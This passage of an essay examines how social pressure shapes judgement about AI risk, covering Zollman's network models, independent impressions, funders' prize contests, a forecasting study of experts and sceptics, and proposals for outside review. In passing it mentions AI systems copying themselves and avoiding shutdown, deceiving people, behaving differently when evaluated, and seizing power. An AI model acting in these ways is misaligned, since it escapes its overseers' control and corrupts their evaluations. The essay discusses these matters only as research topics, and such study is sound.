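Employees who stay would also find it harder to admit that their work is dangerous, because they would be confessing to something shameful. Bengio thought that researchers already turn to reassuring arguments to keep thinking well of themselves, and public hostility would give them more reason to do so. More than a thousand people were able to sign "Pacing the Frontier" without giving up their jobs or their self-respect, and fewer might have signed if it had meant accepting that they were villains. Miller's supporters could reply that public hostility helped persuade the signatories, and the list of names does not rule that out.

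Disgust also does not respond well to evidence. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, people who had learned to despise the field would have no particular reason to notice. AI companies and their allies could also use stigma to make it shameful to express fear. If a campaign succeeded through stigma, outsiders could not tell whether the remaining researchers were convinced or intimidated.

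Shame seems to work better against particular acts. OpenAI dropped the threat in its exit agreements within days of the first newspaper reports, and nobody had to regard everyone at the company as evil. The public could also condemn companies for hiding test results or punishing employees who report a danger. An employee could then expose such an act and gain respect for it without first disowning her profession.

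## Proposals that keep judgement independent

People who feel free to speak can still make the same mistake if they formed their opinions by listening to one another. A research group could keep its members apart until each has reached a conclusion, but then they would miss evidence that might have corrected them. Anyone who wants independent judgement therefore has to decide what people should share and when.

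### When less communication helps

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that scientists sometimes do better if they know less about one another's results. He imagined four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each works on the treatment she prefers, so only the last two test the new one.

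Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. If everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence that it is better drops from 66 to 46 per cent. All four go back to the old treatment, and because they learn nothing about the new one by working on the old one, they never discover their mistake. In Zollman's example, each test has a 40 per cent chance of misleading them, so this happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4²). If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56 per cent confident and would have run another test.

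Zollman then simulated larger groups. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only her two neighbours' results, while in another, everyone saw all the results. Researchers in the ring settled on the better option more often but took much longer. He also tried every possible network of six people and found that accuracy fell as the number of links rose. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discourages only a few people, and the others carry on collecting evidence. In a dense one, about four times as many people switched options after a disappointing round.

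Something like this happened in research on stomach ulcers. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) recount in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* how an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause. Most researchers settled on excess acid, and work on bacteria almost stopped. A few dissenters kept the idea alive, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence that bacteria were responsible. The case shows that the danger is real but not how common it is, because histories are rarely written about the many ideas that were rightly abandoned.

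*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) shows that separation helps in Zollman's model only when the group is small, each round produces little data and the options are nearly equal. Zollman had assumed that the old option worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent.

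Even where separation makes a group more accurate, the gain can be small and the delay long. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring found it every time. But the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. If a round lasted a month, the ring would take about 165 years.

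Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that don't require anyone to ignore good data. Researchers could demand more evidence before they drop a theory, or some could keep testing the unpopular option. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, the ring did better than the fully connected group when people rarely tried the option they thought worse, but did worse when they tried it about a third of the time.

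But too few people may volunteer to do this testing. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, a 2022 economic model, describes how people leave experimenting to others when they can easily see the results. A young researcher has even less reason to volunteer, because she bears all the damage to her career if the unpopular option fails. A funder could solve this by paying a few people to pursue ideas that most of the field has given up on.

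Research on AI risk is hard in the way Zollman's model requires, because decisive tests are rare and each yields little data. But much of the evidence about the danger reaches people regardless of what they work on. A computer vision researcher who had dismissed AI risk could still read about the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the doctors in Zollman's model learned nothing more about the treatment they had abandoned. The model therefore fits the choice of a research agenda better than belief in the danger. For example, if every safety group dropped interpretability after two disappointing papers, nobody would find out whether a third approach worked.

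The researchers in the model also exchange results rather than opinions. Copying and social pressure work largely through opinions, so a group could share data immediately but wait a little before sharing opinions.

### Recording an independent impression

An independent impression is the view a person would hold on the evidence alone, before adjusting for what others think. It can take account of an expert's reasons, but not the mere fact that the expert believes something. EA Forum's *Independent impression*, an entry in the effective altruists' online reference guide, traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that it had no accepted term. The entry notes that Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction, between a probability "by my lights" and one "all things considered", in a later post about epistemic modesty, which means giving weight to other people's judgement.

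The distinction matters most when someone combines several people's estimates. Suppose a grant-maker asks three people for the chance of a permanent loss of control over AI this century. Edith, a well-known expert, says 30 per cent. Ruth's own impression is 5 per cent, and her colleague Omar's is 13 per cent. Both have heard Edith's figure and, out of respect for her, each reports the average of hers and their own.

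| | Independent impression | Reported view |
|---|---|---|
| Edith | 30% | 30% |
| Ruth | 5% | 17.5% |
| Omar | 13% | 21.5% |
| Average | 16% | 23% |

The grant-maker averages the reported views and gets 23 per cent. She thinks she has given each person a third of the weight, but Edith has two-thirds of it, because half of Ruth's answer and half of Omar's come from Edith. Even if the grant-maker leaves Edith's answer out, she still counts Edith's opinion twice, through Ruth and Omar. Edith may deserve the extra weight, but the grant-maker should decide that, and she can do so only if Ruth and Omar report both numbers.

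The error grows if people keep talking. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of the field, describes models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours'. They count the same opinions again each time, and the best-connected people end up with the most influence. Everyone usually converges on one number, even though no new evidence has arrived. In two experiments cited in the review, groups' estimates leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected people. In a community where almost everybody reads the same few writers, agreement may largely reflect those writers' first guesses.

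Reporting both numbers also makes it easier to disagree politely. Ruth can tell her new colleagues at the safety organisation that the arguments alone leave her at 5 per cent, but that she plans her work around 15 per cent because they know more than she does. This doesn't question anyone's competence, and her colleagues can then ask which argument she finds weak. *Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, makes the related argument that someone who defers to the experts but still finds her original reasoning convincing can help the group become more accurate by keeping track of that inclination.

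Recording independent judgements before a discussion takes little effort. Before a meeting, each person writes down a probability and their main reasons. The organiser reveals all the answers at once, the group discusses them, and everyone writes down a second probability. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a similar procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. The forecasting site Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects made far fewer errors when they wrote down their answers before learning other people's answers.

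The hardest part is knowing what one would think alone. Ruth and Omar may both have learned the arguments from Edith's book, in which case their impressions depend on the evidence she selected, even if they ignore her number. A person who has spent five years in a safety organisation can't easily discount its influence. The best time to ask people what they think is on their first day in a job, and an employer that kept the answers could later see how far its staff's views had converged.

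Writing the number down also doesn't protect people from social pressure if they have to sign it. If Ruth's director treats 5 per cent as a sign of poor judgement, she will write 20. Anonymous answers solve this in a large organisation but not in a team of four, where everybody can guess who wrote the lowest figure.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Some funders have offered money for disagreement they were not otherwise getting. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-maker, announced prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would change its assumptions about AI. The fund said it might be so wrong that its work on AI was "a misguided sideshow", but that it might also be worrying too little.

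The contest had an unusually clear test of success because the fund published its own estimates in advance, including a 15 per cent chance that humanity would catastrophically lose control of AGI if somebody built it by 2070. An entrant could win a large prize by moving that estimate below 7 per cent or above 35 per cent. Entrants could therefore earn as much by arguing that the fund had exaggerated the danger as by arguing that it had underestimated it.

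The fund itself would have judged whether it had changed its mind, and it would have had to pay out a lot of money if it said yes. To reduce this problem, it planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, award separate prizes. But FTX collapsed in November, six weeks before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody learned whether prizes of that size would have changed its estimates.

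Open Philanthropy ran its smaller contest the following year, with $225,000 for six essays. It covered the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges' initial estimates of the second probability ranged from about 5 to 50 per cent, so no entrant could win simply by repeating a view the judges shared.

Most of the winners argued that AGI was further off, or less dangerous, than many safety researchers believed. One of the two top prizes went to an essay by three economists, who pointed out that interest rates would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon. The other went to an essay criticising the idea that human evolution shows how an AI's abilities might suddenly outrun its training. Open Philanthropy said that its judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays, and had rewarded some for clearly stating conclusions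 the judges rejected.

It is unclear how much the essays changed anyone's mind, because the foundation doesn't appear to have published the judges' before-and-after estimates. Its spending on AI safety has since grown greatly. The judges may have read the essays carefully and found them unconvincing, or they may have paid for criticism and carried on as before. Publishing both sets of estimates would have taken almost no effort and would have helped show which happened.

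A prize can compensate a critic for her time, but not for any funding she loses as a result. Suppose a researcher has a 2 per cent chance of winning $50,000, and thinks her essay also gives her a 2 per cent chance of losing a $100,000 grant. Her expected gain is $1,000 and her expected loss is $2,000, so she will stay out. Prizes therefore mostly attract people with little to lose, such as academics with secure jobs in other fields. Letting people enter under a pseudonym would help those who depend on the funder.

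### Concerned experts and sceptics

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a study to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk. It paid 11 experts on the subject who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, to spend about eight weeks reading, writing and arguing with one another. It published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 per cent. By the end, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Almost all of the narrowing came from the worried group, which still thought such a catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did. The institute concluded that neither side had changed its mind substantially.

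The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. They were to choose questions that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point on average. So even a major discovery about AI by 2030 would probably leave the two sides far apart.

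The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage. The sceptics tended to expect slower change and to trust that people would respond to warning signs, while the worried group thought a system more capable than humans could leave people no time to respond.

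These results count against two social explanations of the disagreement. If the sceptics had never heard the arguments because their colleagues found the subject embarrassing, eight weeks with worried experts should have changed their views considerably. If they were already privately worried, they had an unusually safe opportunity to say so. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute in 2022, with 169 participants, months of paid discussion also brought the views of experts and superforecasters only slightly closer together.

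The study can't rule out social pressure, though. Participants kept the same friends and colleagues, and a safety researcher whose risk estimate dropped from 25 per cent to 1 per cent would have had to explain the change to them. The institute had also assigned people to a side, which may have made them feel responsible for defending it. And a person's general outlook, such as how readily she expects dramatic change, may come from the people she has spent her career with. A better test would follow people who switch communities and ask them the same questions every year.

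The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the study also provides little evidence about researchers without firm views, whose opinions are probably easier for a group to change. The study measured only what participants believed. Even if social pressure did not contribute to the gap between 0.12 and 20 per cent, it could still determine which of the 22 would repeat their estimates at work.

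### A code of conduct and outside reviewers

A debate between individuals depends on their goodwill. Navaie proposes rules instead. His 2026 code of epistemic norms, which accompanied his check of ten alignment papers, has eight principles. Authors would, for example, publish their hypotheses before running an experiment, report failures as well as successes, and keep a list of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would have to commission at least one independent team to try to break the result.

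The requirements would grow with the stakes. Someone exploring a new idea would mainly have to label her guesses as guesses. A company that used a result to justify releasing a model would have to follow all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous details, but only after a committee that includes outsiders had signed a public record of the decision. A critic could then appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be people who had not taken part in the first decision.

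Rules like these could reduce social pressure by making criticism an ordinary duty. A researcher who attacks a friend's paper because the journal assigned her to is not being disloyal, just as Grace's fire warden is not being timid. This works only if the critic comes from outside the author's circle, and a small field may not have enough qualified outsiders.

The code is also stricter about claims that AI is safe than about claims that it is dangerous. Navaie wants researchers to scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. A paper reporting that a method makes AI systems less deceptive would need an outside check, but a paper reporting that systems are deceptive might not, unless officials or companies relied on it. He can defend this by arguing that false reassurance about a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. Still, the code would do little to correct a community that overestimates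 the danger, and a code that asked for outside checks on both kinds of claim would be fairer.

Journals, funders and laboratories could adopt the code now, but each has a reason to wait. A company that pays for hostile replications while its rivals don't will publish later and look worse. Navaie recognises this and treats adoption as a coordination problem. A large funder could solve much of it by paying for outside checks and making them a condition of its bigger grants.

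Nobody has yet tried the whole code. Navaie reports that coders who scored eight published papers against it reached an agreement of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that people can apply the rules consistently, but it does not show that papers which follow them are more likely to be right. He has only proposed the studies that would test this. The draft also gives the eighth principle two meanings, one about avoiding bias and one about helping decision-makers, so it needs some editing before anyone enforces it.

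A simpler form of outside review already exists. When Open Philanthropy published Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on whether AI systems might seize power, it also published reviews by people with very different opinions. The reviewers' estimates of the risk by 2070 ranged from far below 0.01 per cent to more than 75 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Readers could see that informed people disagreed, and sceptics could see that others shared their doubts. Any organisation that publishes long reports could do the same, and it would mainly require reviewers' time.

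### Separate panels for the same money

Reviewers matter less if the same few people still decide what gets funded. A foundation could divide its budget between two panels that don't see each other's scores. One panel might consist of safety researchers and the other of computer scientists, economists and engineers from outside the community. This would give the foundation some of the benefit of several independent funders, along with some of the extra bad grants.

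The second panel would probably make mistakes that insiders wouldn't, such as funding work that somebody had already done. A foundation could limit the damage by giving the panel a tenth of the budget for the first few years. It would have to let the panel keep that money even when the grants looked odd, because applicants would keep tailoring their proposals to the main panel if they thought the main panel had a veto.

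The Survival and Flourishing Fund already comes closest to this, because it lets many people recommend or approve grants separately. Most of them are insiders in the field, though, so they may overlook the same things it does. Donors can set up such panels without anyone's permission, which makes this one of the easier proposals to try.

Science funders elsewhere have gone further and used lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council awards some of its grants at random among proposals that pass a basic check. Applicants who pass can't improve their chances by guessing what the judges like, so they have less reason to censor themselves. But a lottery also gives up any ability the judges have to tell good proposals from acceptable ones. This loss matters more in AI safety, where some projects could make dangerous systems easier to build, so the initial check would need to be strict.

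### Joint work between near-term and long-term researchers

People can also get independent judgement from a neighbouring community that already doubts their assumptions. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels "near-term" and "long-term" prevented these communities from understanding each other. They suggested that researchers instead specify separately how advanced the AI systems they study are, and how distant, certain and extreme the effects are.

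The answers can reveal subjects that neither camp has claimed. For example, algorithms that now decide who gets a loan or a job might entrench inequality that later generations could not reverse, which would be a long-term effect of a near-term system. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions, and they placed most of their own work in this area.

Answering the questions takes an author one paragraph, which a conference could request on the submission form. The answers would let Ruth say that she studies advanced systems and uncertain harms without declaring loyalty to a camp. But they would not settle the real disagreement about priorities, because two researchers who understand each other perfectly may still compete for the same grant. The two authors placed several research centres on a chart of this kind, but there seems to be no study of whether using it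 improves judgement.

Besides clearer language, Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programmes and conferences for AI safety and AI ethics. Their network data showed that specialists in the two fields mostly work apart, but they see natural partners in them. For example, safety researchers try to understand how models work internally, and ethics researchers want automated decisions that the people affected can understand. Both fields also need ways to hold someone or something responsible when humans can't check every decision.

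A joint project could start with one model that a hospital uses to rank patients. An ethics researcher would look for groups the model treats unfairly, and a safety researcher would test whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under evaluation. Each would have to explain her evidence to someone without her background. They would probably take longer than either would alone, and a hiring committee in either field might not give them full credit, so funders and universities would have to reward the extra work.

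Ethics researchers who see extinction risk as a distraction may also object to lending it respectability, and some safety researchers find calls for justice too vague to build into a system. The two fields share some venues, such as the meetings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but in Roytburg and Miller's study 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields.

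Zollman's work suggests a reason not to merge the communities completely. Zollman lists having people ignore certain parts of their field as one way to keep several lines of research alive. Two camps that rarely listen to each other are less likely to abandon the same idea at the same time, although they may also become more hostile and miss each other's discoveries.

As a compromise, the two camps could keep their own laboratories and reviewers but regularly test each other's main claims. A safety group could give an ethics group its records of supposed scheming by AI models and ask for an ordinary explanation. The ethics group could ask the safety group to test its evidence of bias in the same way. Each group would write down what it expected to find before opening the other's files.
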